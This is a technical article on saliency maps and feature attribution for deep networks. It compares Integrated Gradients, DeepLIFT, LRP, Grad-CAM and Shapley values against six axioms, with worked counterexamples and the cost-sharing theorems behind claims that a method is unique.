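# Saliency maps for deep networks: axioms, tests and visualisation

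## What a saliency map is and why it is hard to check

An attribution method takes one prediction by a trained model and scores how much each input feature contributed to it. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and a saliency map is a picture of their scores, usually a heatmap laid over the photograph. The best-known methods date from 2013 to 2017. Researchers built them for deep networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple computing units and have weights that are hard to interpret directly. Developers use the maps to look for faults in a model, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a suggested diagnosis. These uses depend on the scores being correct, but for a real network there are no known correct scores to check them against.

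### The attribution problem

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a definition that fits most of the methods. The network is represented by a function F that takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as the pixel intensities of a photograph, and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as the network's score for the label "fireboat". A second input x′, the baseline, represents the absence of anything to detect; for photographs, the paper uses a black image. An attribution is a list of n numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to F(x), measured against x′. The contribution is positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it.

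The baseline is needed because calling something the cause of an outcome implies a comparison with what would have happened without it. A pixel in a photograph always has some value and cannot simply be missing, so somebody has to choose the value that counts as "without".

Scores are easy to find for a linear model. Suppose a model predicts the price of a flat, in thousands, as 50 + 3 × (floor area in square metres) − 2 × (distance from the station in kilometres). A flat of 60 square metres, 10 kilometres from the station, is then priced at 50 + 180 − 20 = 210. Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value gives scores of +180 for area and −20 for distance. These scores are natural because they and the constant add up to the exact price, and because setting the area to zero lowers the price by 180 whatever the distance. This method implicitly compares each feature with a baseline of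 zero. If the baseline is instead a flat of 50 square metres, area contributes only 3 × (60 − 50) = +30. The scores therefore depend on the baseline even for a linear model, but once the baseline is chosen, there is little room for disagreement about them.

Deep networks are harder to interpret. The first-layer weights capture only a small part of the network's logic, and later weights apply to quantities that no person would recognise. The effect of one feature also depends on the others. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate this with a tiny network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. If both inputs are 1 and both baseline values are 0, the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1. Resetting either input alone to 0 changes nothing, which suggests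 a score of zero for each. Resetting both returns the output to 0, which suggests that they share a score of 1. Splitting that score evenly seems fair, but the function doesn't determine how to divide it.

The same freedom exists on a much larger scale in a real classifier. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that if the scores only have to add up to the prediction, there is one equation with as many unknowns as there are features, and infinitely many solutions. Each method picks a solution by adding its own assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from a survey of the field, in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They also report that in a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction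 was below 0.5.

### The methods that recur

The gradient is the rate at which the network's score changes when a pixel changes slightly, and it has the same role as a coefficient in a linear model. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it with a single backward pass through the network, took its absolute value, and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. Their map therefore ranks pixels by how strongly a small change in each affects the score, but doesn't show whether the change raises or lowers it.

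Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, which follows the linear recipe more closely. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate is exact for a linear model but can be far off for other models.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which changes the backward pass at the network's ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU passes the signal back only if both its input and the returning signal are positive. The resulting maps are sharper, but they are no longer true gradients and can hide evidence against the label.

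Two methods divide the prediction itself among the inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP starts with the output score and divides it backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total constant. Many rules for dividing the score keep the total constant, and the basic rule equals gradient times input in ReLU networks, provided the calculation includes the units' constant terms. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar and colleagues, 2017) instead passes back the difference between each unit's activation on the input and on the baseline. In the two-input network above, where the gradient is zero, DeepLIFT's basic rule gives each input a half.

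Grad-CAM uses a late layer of a convolutional network, which represents the image as a stack of coarse grids that respond to different visual patterns. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) weighted each grid by its average gradient for the chosen label, added the grids together and discarded the negative values. The result had 14 × 14 cells in the networks they used, and they stretched it to cover the photograph, so a Grad-CAM map highlights regions rather than single pixels.

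*SmoothGrad* (2017) can be added to any gradient-based method. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps.

Shapley-based scores come from game theory. A feature's score is the change in the model's output when that feature is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made this the basis of a family of scores called SHAP. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features and far too many orders to try, so in practice people approximate the scores.

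Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds up gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the input. They defended it mainly with axioms because they thought the available tests were poor.

### When a map looks wrong

An example from a companion post on the method, Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features*, shows the trouble with testing. The Inception image classifier gave a photograph of a fireboat a score of 0.999961 for the correct label, but gradient times input highlighted pixels below a bridge, which seemed to have nothing to do with fireboats. The post blames gradient times input, partly because the prediction was correct, but this is a weak reason because a network can reach the right label from the wrong pixels. Stronger evidence is that the scores of all the pixels added up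 to 0.000046, so the map left nearly the whole prediction unexplained. When the photograph was scaled up in brightness from black, the network's score rose sharply at first and levelled off at about a fifth of full brightness. At full brightness the gradient was therefore almost zero, as in the two-input network.

Most odd-looking maps come without such a clue. One photograph in the 2017 paper shows a cabbage butterfly, and IG highlighted pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. A common test at the time measured the share of the attribution that fell inside boxes people had drawn around objects, so it would count the highlighted leaf as a mistake. But photographs of butterflies often include leaves, and a network trained on them may well use a leaf as evidence. The map is right if the network does use the leaf, and the method is at fault if it doesn't, but the share inside the box is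 the same either way.

One way to check the map is to cover the leaf and see whether the network's score falls, which is the idea behind deletion tests. But a butterfly next to a blank patch is an off-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because of the patch even if the leaf didn't matter. Sundararajan and colleagues thought this was less of a worry for linear and logistic models, which are too simple to produce strange outputs when a feature is missing. For deep networks, they wrote that they could think of no empirical test that separated a misbehaving model, a misbehaving method and the side effects of altering the data.

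They searched for such a test and did not find one, which does not prove that none exists. The failed search explains why they turned to axioms, which concern only the method. Axioms exclude only the faults that someone has thought to write down, so the argument does not fully support their conclusion that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the method.

A fourth possible reason that a map looks unconvincing is the way it was drawn. Signed scores can be turned into a picture in different ways, and the same paper uses more than one. For a network that grades diabetic eye disease, it shows positive scores in green and negative ones in red. The lesions in one retina came out negative inside and positive around the rim, which the paper takes as a sign that the network responds to the boundary. For the fireboat, it discards the signs, adds up the three colour values and uses the total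 to dim the unimportant parts of the photograph. If the retina had been drawn that way, the picture would not have shown that the inside and the rim of a lesion pushed the prediction in opposite directions.

### Faithful to the model, or convincing to a person

The butterfly example also shows why a sensible-looking map is poor evidence of how a network reached its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. If the network relies on the leaf, a map that highlights only the butterfly would be more plausible but less faithful than one that highlights the leaf.

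Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Labels drawn by people are no better as a test, since they mark what the model ought to use. An explanation can even help users without being faithful at all. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an artificial system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had no part in any answer. They also warn that a judge who sees a plausible but unfaithful account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend may be worse off than with no account.

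Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind in a medical experiment, reported in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*. They trained a network to tell three types of brain tumour apart, using 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. They then trained a second version with an added objective that rewards consistency in Grad-CAM maps when the image is flipped or cropped. In the second version's maps, the brightest point fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%, and the share of the map's total weight inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Three measures of faithfulness, all based on removing or restoring highlighted parts of the image, showed no matching gain. One favoured the second version, one favoured the first, and one was level.

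This is a small study, with one dataset, one attribution method and one random seed, and its faithfulness measures have the altered-image problem described above. The results for pituitary tumours are perhaps the most informative. Both versions classified them with over 94% accuracy, yet the brightest point of the map landed on the tumour less than 13% of the time. We cannot tell from this experiment whether the maps are bad or the network really used parts of the image outside the tumour, which earlier work had shown can be used to guess the tumour type in this dataset.

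Faithfulness is also hard to assess. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, defines a faithful map as one that picks out all the image regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Applying this definition requires deciding how large a region to alter, what to replace it with, and which question the map should answer. The pixels that explain "why a husky?" may differ from those that explain "why a husky and not a shih-tzu?", and *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus in the field on what saliency maps are for. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because any summary of a model leaves something out. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

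Researchers have tried to answer that question with axioms and theorems, and with experiments that change the baseline or the input, randomise the model's weights, remove highlighted pixels, or build in a known answer beforehand. Others have studied how the scores are turned into images and how people use those images.

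## Axioms, and the counterexamples that test methods against them

An axiom is a condition that an attribution method should meet for every network and every input. One counterexample is enough to show that a method violates an axiom, and it can be a network of three or four units, small enough to work through by hand. The test therefore doesn't require knowing the correct scores for a real photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues justified integrated gradients (IG) with six axioms, several of which came from economists who study how to share the cost of a joint project among its users.

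### The six axioms and their motives

Sensitivity applies when an input and a baseline differ in only one feature. If the network's predictions for the two differ, that feature must get a non-zero score, since nothing else changed that could explain the difference. Dummy requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on. In the economists' setting, somebody whose demands never affect the cost of the project pays nothing.

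Implementation invariance is more contentious. It requires that two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same attributions, however differently their units are wired. Sundararajan and colleagues gave two reasons for requiring it. First, attribution means assigning credit or blame for an output to the inputs, and this definition doesn't involve the units in between. Second, a network with more weights than it needs may be able to represent one function in several ways. Training can end at any of them, depending on the random starting weights, and the researchers considered it undesirable for the attributions to depend on which one it reaches.

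Completeness requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′), the prediction at the input minus the prediction at the baseline. This was already a goal of LRP and DeepLIFT. It matters most when people use the network's numerical output and not just its top label, as with a model that estimates insurance premiums. It also lets a reader treat scores as shares of the prediction. For one molecule that a network classified as active against a biological target, the 2017 paper reports that bonded pairs of atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%.

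Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two networks, its attributions must be the same weighted sum of the two networks' attributions. This preserves the model's additive structure. For example, if a hospital averages the outputs of two networks, each input feature's score should be the average of its scores from the two networks.

Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output, as in any function of x₁ + x₂. Under the symmetry axiom, two such features must get equal scores if they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Together with completeness, this means each input in the earlier two-input network must get half of the score.

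### Computing Integrated Gradients

IG moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and averages each feature's gradient on the way. It then multiplies that average by the distance the feature has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the distance covered. With a black baseline, α = 0.3 is the photograph at 30% of its brightness.

The standard example of why IG averages the gradient is the network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Both the raw gradient and gradient times input therefore give x a score of 0, which violates sensitivity. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 1/2. IG multiplies this average by the distance of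 2 and gives x a score of 1, the whole change in output.

Whether this is a fault in the gradient depends on what the gradient is used for. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an investor whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, which correctly suggests putting the next dollar into the second. But the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000. Sensitivity is a reasonable requirement for a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, but a raw gradient map shows how the prediction responds to small changes in those inputs.

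Nobody can solve the integral exactly for a real network, so software approximates it with a sum. It computes the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the line, averages the results and multiplies the average by xᵢ − xᵢ′. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation network. They recommended using completeness to check the approximation, by comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(x′) and adding steps if the two don't roughly match.

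In the one-ReLU example with 20 steps, nine of the points fall where the gradient is 1 (counting it as zero at the bend), so the score is 2 × 9/20 = 0.9. The correct total is 1, so the check shows that 20 steps are too few. With 300 steps the score is 0.993. The check detects errors in the total but not in how the total is divided among features. A method that attributed the entire prediction to the top-left pixel of every photograph would pass.

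IG meets all six axioms, most of them for simple reasons. Implementation invariance holds because gradients depend only on the function. Dummy holds because a feature the function ignores has a gradient of zero everywhere. Linearity holds because averages and gradients of a weighted sum are themselves weighted sums. Symmetry holds because two symmetric features that start and end equal stay equal along a straight line, so their gradients stay equal too. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the effects of the small movements along the line gives the total change in output.

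### Why completeness does not guarantee sensitivity

The 2017 paper argued that completeness implies sensitivity. The argument was that the scores must add up to the change in the prediction, so if only one feature differs between the input and the baseline, that feature must receive all of it. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that this also requires unchanged features to score zero. IG meets this requirement because it multiplies by xᵢ − xᵢ′, but other attribution methods may not. For example, a method that assigns the whole change in the prediction to the top-left pixel is complete, but if only some other pixel has changed, that pixel still scores zero.

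Path methods can fail in the same way if the path doubles back. Consider F(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). Only x₁ differs between them, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the path first raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 1, and finally lowers x₂ to 0. The output stays at 0 for the first two stages and rises to 1 in the third, when only x₂ is changing. So x₂ gets a score of 1 and x₁ gets 0, even though x₂ ends where it began. The scores add up to the change in output, but the attribution violates sensitivity. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the implication holds for monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. Sarpong and Commey still list the implication without this condition in their 2026 survey.

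### Two networks, one function

The best-known counterexample against layer-by-layer methods uses two small networks from the appendix of the 2017 paper:

- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

They differ only in that network A subtracts 1 after the inner ReLU and network B subtracts it before. When x₁ is at least 1, this makes no difference. When x₁ is below 1, the outer ReLU in both networks receives zero or a negative number and outputs 0. The two networks therefore compute the same function. Both output 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

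IG follows the points (3α, α). Both networks output 0 until α = 1/2, and after that the gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The average gradients along the path are therefore 1/2 and −1/2. Multiplying them by the distances of 3 and 1 gives scores of (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, which add up to 1, the change in output along the path.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule replaces the gradient of each ReLU with a discrete gradient, which is the change in the unit's output between baseline and input divided by the change in its pre-activation. In network A, both inner ReLUs have a discrete gradient of 1. The outer ReLU's pre-activation goes from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input, while its output goes from 0 to 1, so its discrete gradient is 1/2. Multiplying through the layers gives x₁ a score of 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 and x₂ a score of −0.5, the same scores as IG.

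In network B, the ReLU that handles x₁ receives −1 at the baseline and 2 at the input, and its output goes from 0 to 2, so its discrete gradient is 2/3. The outer ReLU's input and output both go from 0 to 1, so its discrete gradient is 1. The scores are 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. They still add up to 1, but they differ from network A's scores.

Sundararajan and colleagues explain the discrepancy by the chain rule, under which the gradient of a network is the product of the gradients of its parts, summed over all the routes through it. This is why ordinary gradients don't depend on the wiring. Discrete gradients don't obey the rule in general. The 2017 paper illustrates this with a misleading inequality. It has only one quantity at each stage, so the ratios cancel and the two sides are equal. The rule can fail when a unit combines several inputs. As the input to network B moves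 away from the baseline, the signal into the outer ReLU starts at 0, dips to −1/3 and then climbs to 1. The Rescale rule uses only the two ends, so the dip has no effect on its discrete gradient. IG averages the product of the gradients along the path, while DeepLIFT multiplies separate averages, and the results can differ.

A method that gives A and B different scores can break other axioms too. Subtracting B's output from A's gives a network whose output is always 0. Neither input affects it, so the dummy axiom requires both scores to be 0, but the Rescale rule gives (−0.5, 0.5). A second network adds A's output on (3x₁, x₂) to B's output on (3x₂, x₁). Swapping x₁ and x₂ doesn't change the total. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), symmetry therefore requires equal scores, but the Rescale rule gives 0.5 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₂.

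Guided Backpropagation fails on network A in a different way. When x₁ stays at 3 and x₂ rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 2 to 1, so Sensitivity requires a non-zero score for x₂. But Guided Backpropagation gives x₂ a score of zero, because it blocks negative signals and the signal returning to the ReLU that handles x₂ is negative. The raw gradient gives x₂ a score of −1.

The result for LRP depends on whether it assigns part of the prediction to the biases, the constant terms inside the units (here, the −1 in each network). If it does, LRP's basic rule gives (3, −1) for both networks. That is invariant, but the scores add up to 2 because the remaining −1 goes to the bias. If it assigns nothing to the biases, the rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for A and (2, −1) for B, exactly as DeepLIFT does. So on these two networks, basic LRP can be invariant or complete, but not both. The second version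 matches the failure that Sundararajan and colleagues reported for LRP.

More recent variants of LRP still have this problem. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply internal quantities together, and a variant called AttnLRP gives each of the two factors half of the score. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this rule to x₁ × x₂ × x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network multiplies the first two numbers first, x₃ gets 12 and the others get 6 each. If it multiplies the last two first, x₁ gets 12 and the others get 6 each. IG with a zero baseline gives each number 8 in either case.

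You et al. then compared two small networks on shrunken images of handwritten digits. The networks did the same multiplications in a different order, and their scores were not fully correlated. Both networks left out the softmax, which turns raw numbers into proportions between the multiplications in a standard transformer. The multiplications can't simply be regrouped when the softmax is included, so You et al. only suggest that standard transformers may have the same problem.

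### When the methods coincide

Methods that look unrelated sometimes produce the same scores, and knowing when this happens shows where their disagreements come from. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP's basic rule and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule both amount to ordinary backpropagation with one substitution. At each non-linear unit, LRP replaces the gradient with the unit's output divided by its input, while DeepLIFT uses the ratio of changes described above. LRP then multiplies the result by the network's input, and DeepLIFT multiplies it by the difference between that input and the baseline.

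Basic LRP matches gradient times input in ReLU networks because a ReLU's output divided by its input is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't, just like its gradient. The match requires the version of LRP in which biases can take a share of the relevance. It fails for sigmoid units, which output 0.5 when their input is 0, so the ratio of output to input can become very large near 0. Ancona and colleagues found that, with sigmoid units, LRP concentrated its scores on a few features and gave no meaningful picture.

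Basic LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every non-linear unit outputs 0 when it receives 0. A ReLU network without biases meets both conditions, so gradient times input, LRP and DeepLIFT all give the same attributions. IG with a zero baseline gives them too, because the gradient of such a network is constant along the line from zero to the input. Much of the difference between these methods therefore comes from how they handle biases.

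DeepLIFT and IG are not always equal in ordinary networks, as networks A and B show. But in tests on image and text classifiers, Ancona and colleagues found that the two usually agreed closely, and they recommended DeepLIFT as a faster approximation. The exception was a network that multiplies signals together. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂) outputs 2 at (3, 1). With a zero baseline, IG attributes 4/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂. DeepLIFT, in the form they analysed, attributes 2 to each input, so it violates completeness because the attributions sum to 4 instead of 2.

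If the model is linear, all these methods agree with each other and with occlusion, which resets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records the drop in output. For linear models only, the sum of the scores for any group of features also predicts the effect of removing that group. In other models, features interact, and one number per feature cannot describe every interaction.

### Which methods meet which axioms

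The table assumes a single fixed baseline, which is always zero for gradient times input and LRP. It also assumes that the network doesn't multiply signals together.

| Method | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Completeness | Dummy | Linearity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient, with its sign | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient times input; basic LRP in ReLU networks if biases take a share | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
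| Guided Backpropagation | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Basic LRP if biases take nothing | not always | no | if the output at zero is 0 | no | for networks side by side | no |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | yes | no | yes | no | for networks side by side | no |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley values with a fixed baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

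Two rows have "yes" throughout, so IG is not the only method that satisfies all of these axioms. Later papers have tried to prove that it is the only method satisfying some set of axioms. In practice, IG needs far less computation than the other method.

The entries for DeepLIFT and LRP conflict with part of the survey by Sarpong and Commey, published in July 2026. One of its tables lists DeepLIFT as implementation invariant with the Rescale rule, and LRP as invariant with "standard rules". Another table lists both as only conditionally invariant. The conditions, given in an appendix, are the Rescale rule and a suitable architecture for DeepLIFT, and standard rules and no biases for LRP.

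The unconditional "yes" for DeepLIFT cannot be right, because networks A and B are plain ReLU networks with a single baseline, and their scores under the Rescale rule still differ. The survey also lists DeepLIFT as satisfying dummy and symmetry, but the combined networks are counterexamples to both. In ReLU networks without biases and with a zero baseline, however, DeepLIFT and basic LRP both reduce to gradient times input, so they share its invariance.

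Standard LRP rules can fail even when the network has no biases. One popular rule passes the score back only to units that made a positive contribution. Suppose a network outputs a + b − b, with a = 1 and b = 9. The output always equals a, so b should get nothing. But the rule ignores the negative term and divides the score in proportion to the two positive ones, so b gets nine tenths. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) used this kind of cancellation on an image classifier in which some regions had no connection to the output. Adding one layer whose extra signals cancelled out left the function unchanged, yet most of the score moved to the disconnected regions.

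### The case for layer-by-layer rules

Some who work with LRP accept that implementation invariance is desirable and try to restore it. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) proposes rewriting each network in a standard form before applying the rules. A common case is batch normalisation, which rescales signals and often sits next to a convolution. At prediction time both are linear, so software can merge them into one layer without changing the function. Two networks that differ only in whether these layers are merged then get the same scores. However, this method removes only the differences that the standard form covers. In networks A and B, a ReLU separates the linear steps, so they can't be merged and the two networks' scores still differ.

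Others defend propagation rules by their results. *AttnLRP* (2024) argues that gradient times input takes little compute but is noisy and not very faithful, while propagation rules can be adapted to each new type of operation and still need only one backward pass. Ancona and colleagues, whose equivalence results concern gradients, also say they are not claiming that gradient-based methods are better in general, since other backpropagation methods have desirable properties of their own. Researchers still actively use the approach. For example, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* (2025) compares and extends LRP variants on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.

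Experiments give this defence some support. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) applied a randomisation test, which checks whether the map changes when the model's weights do, to a group of methods that modify backpropagation. Only DeepLIFT passed. A method can therefore break implementation invariance and still respond to what the model has learned. According to You and colleagues, AttnLRP, whose multiplication rule breaks the axiom, does better than an older variant, CP-LRP, on tests that insert or delete highlighted features.

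However, in tests of BERT on film reviews, CP-LRP came closer than AttnLRP to the results of leaving out one word at a time. The choice of test partly decides which variant looks better, and this one isn't neutral either. Leaving out one feature at a time gives zero to both inputs in the saturated two-input network from the previous section, and 24 to each factor in the product of 2, 3 and 4.

One can also reject the axiom outright. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, two networks that reach the same answer by different routes may need different explanations. Network A applies the threshold of 1 to x₁ and x₂ together, while in network B x₁ has to clear it alone before x₂ enters the calculation. On this view, DeepLIFT's different scores for A and B could reflect how the networks work, and the axiom would forbid a method from reporting that difference.

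This is a fair objection to implementation invariance as a universal requirement, but it doesn't justify every difference that layer-by-layer rules produce. To defend the Rescale rule's attributions for network B, somebody would have to show that 2 and −1 describe the network's route better than 1.5 and −0.5 do, and the rule gets 2 and −1 by ignoring what happens between the baseline and the input. The objection is even weaker for AttnLRP's rule, where the order in which a network multiplies three numbers determines which one gets half the credit.

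## Theorems that claim only one method will do

IG and Shapley values with a fixed baseline both meet all six axioms, so the axioms alone are no reason to prefer IG. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods, which add up gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. They also claimed that IG, which takes the straight route, is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Neither claim holds as they stated it. Later papers proved corrected versions, but these need extra axioms, so the case for IG over its rivals now depends on whether one accepts them.

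### How to split a telephone bill

The claim about path methods comes from economics. Suppose two departments share a telephone system whose cost is the cube of its total capacity. Department A needs one unit of capacity and department B needs two, so the bill is 3³ = 27. One way to divide it is to imagine the system growing from nothing and to charge each department for the cost its own capacity adds along the way. Capacity gets dearer as the system grows, so the charges depend on the route:

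| Route from (0, 0) to (1, 2) | A pays | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| A's capacity first, then B's | 1 | 26 |
| B's capacity first, then A's | 19 | 8 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley–Shubik rule) | 10 | 17 |
| Both at the same speed until A has enough, then B alone (serial cost rule) | 4 | 23 |
| Both in proportion to their final needs (Aumann–Shapley rule) | 9 | 18 |

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the theory behind the proportional rule in 1974. McLean, Pazgal and Sharkey recount in *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004) how Billera, Heath and Raanan turned it into a pricing mechanism. Billera, Heath and Raanan's 1978 paper on the mechanism was about internal telephone billing rates.

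A cost-sharing problem becomes a saliency problem when the network replaces the cost function, pixel values replace the departments' needs, a black image replaces zero demand, and scores replace the charges. The Aumann–Shapley rule then becomes IG, and the Shapley–Shubik rule becomes the Shapley value with a fixed baseline.

Friedman (2004) proved in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* that a cost-sharing rule must be a path method or a weighted average of path methods if it satisfies completeness and dummy and gives the same charges whether two projects are billed together or separately. Every path is monotone, so no user's demand shrinks along it.

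Sundararajan and colleagues cited this theorem as proof of their claim. They said that cost sharing and attribution are mathematically the same problem when the baseline is zero. Implementation invariance holds automatically because economists work with the cost function itself, not any particular way of computing it.

### Costs never fall, but predictions do

The two problems differ in ways that affect the proof. Lundstrom and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that Friedman considers only smooth cost functions that start at zero and never fall when a demand rises, and only rules whose charges are never negative. These conditions are sensible for dividing a telephone bill, but classifiers often break them. A brighter pixel can lower the score for "fireboat", and completeness will then often require negative attributions.

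Without those conditions, paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms. The detour in the earlier sensitivity example raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 1, and then lowers x₂ to 0. For F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, again with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), the output rises by 1 while x₁ increases and falls by 1 while x₂ decreases. The scores are therefore (1, −1), which add up to the correct total of 0. On any monotone path, x₂ stays at 0, so the output never changes and both scores are 0. Averaging over monotone paths therefore can't give (1, −1), so this method lies outside the family that Friedman's theorem describes.

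The same paper gives a stranger example, using the product of two inputs. At (1, 1), IG gives each input a score of ½. A path that first runs n times clockwise around the edge of the unit square gives ½ + n and ½ − n. With ten laps, the scores are 10.5 and −9.5, and the method still satisfies all four axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether a method that isn't built from paths might satisfy them too.

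To fix this, they add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls as features move from their baseline to their input values, no feature may get a negative score. The axiom serves the same purpose as the economists' ban on negative charges. It rules out the detour above, which gives x₂ a score of −1 even though x₁x₂ never falls between (0, 0) and (1, 0).

Only monotone path methods and their weighted averages satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy. To handle predictions that fall, the proof adds a linear function steep enough that the sum never falls, which is possible because a smooth network has a limit to how steeply it can fall. Friedman's theorem applies to that sum, and the linearity axiom then allows the linear part to be subtracted.

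For networks with ReLU or max units, the result holds only where the paths don't run along a kink. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, give the example of max(x₁, x₂). If the two features are equal at the baseline and equal at the input, IG's straight path runs along the kink, and the gradient IG averages doesn't exist at any point on it. The 2017 paper assumed that a continuous function with a gradient almost everywhere was enough for completeness. Lerma and Lucas showed that it isn't, and proved completeness under the stricter condition that the function's steepness is bounded and its gradient exists at almost every point of the path.

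### Symmetry does not force a straight line

The other half of the 2017 argument was a theorem proved in the paper itself. The idea is easiest to see with x₁x₂ again, this time going from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If the path is drawn in the unit square with x₁ along the bottom, the area under the path is x₁'s score and the area above it is x₂'s. Swapping the two features doesn't change the function, so symmetry requires equal areas, and the diagonal provides them. A path that wiggles across the diagonal might also split the square evenly, so the proof excludes it with another symmetric function, which is flat except over one stretch where the path stays on one side of the diagonal. For that function, the path gives the two features different scores, which violates symmetry.

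This shows that two features must stay equal along the path if they start equal and end equal. The axiom places no restriction on pairs that end unequal, which includes most pairs of pixels. Lerma and Lucas constructed a path that is straight when the features match and bends when they don't. They admit that this path is artificial, and they would not give up straight lines without some justification.

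The serial cost rule for sharing a telephone bill is a less artificial example. It raises the usage of users with equal needs at the same rate until they all reach their totals together, so they pay the same whenever their usage affects the cost in the same way. In an image, the rule would brighten all pixels from black at the same speed and stop each one when it reached its final value. This single monotone path meets all six axioms, but its scores differ from IG's, just as 4 and 23 differ from 9 and 18.

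Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, tried a stronger symmetry axiom that also covers features with unequal values. If a function is symmetric in two features, swapping their values in both the input and the baseline must swap their scores. They found that this axiom doesn't single out IG either, and the serial rule satisfies it.

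*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) replaces the straight path with one adapted to the model, to reduce noise in the map, and proves that the resulting method still preserves symmetry. The method loses linearity, because two networks and their sum may each have a different path.

### Four ways to single out IG

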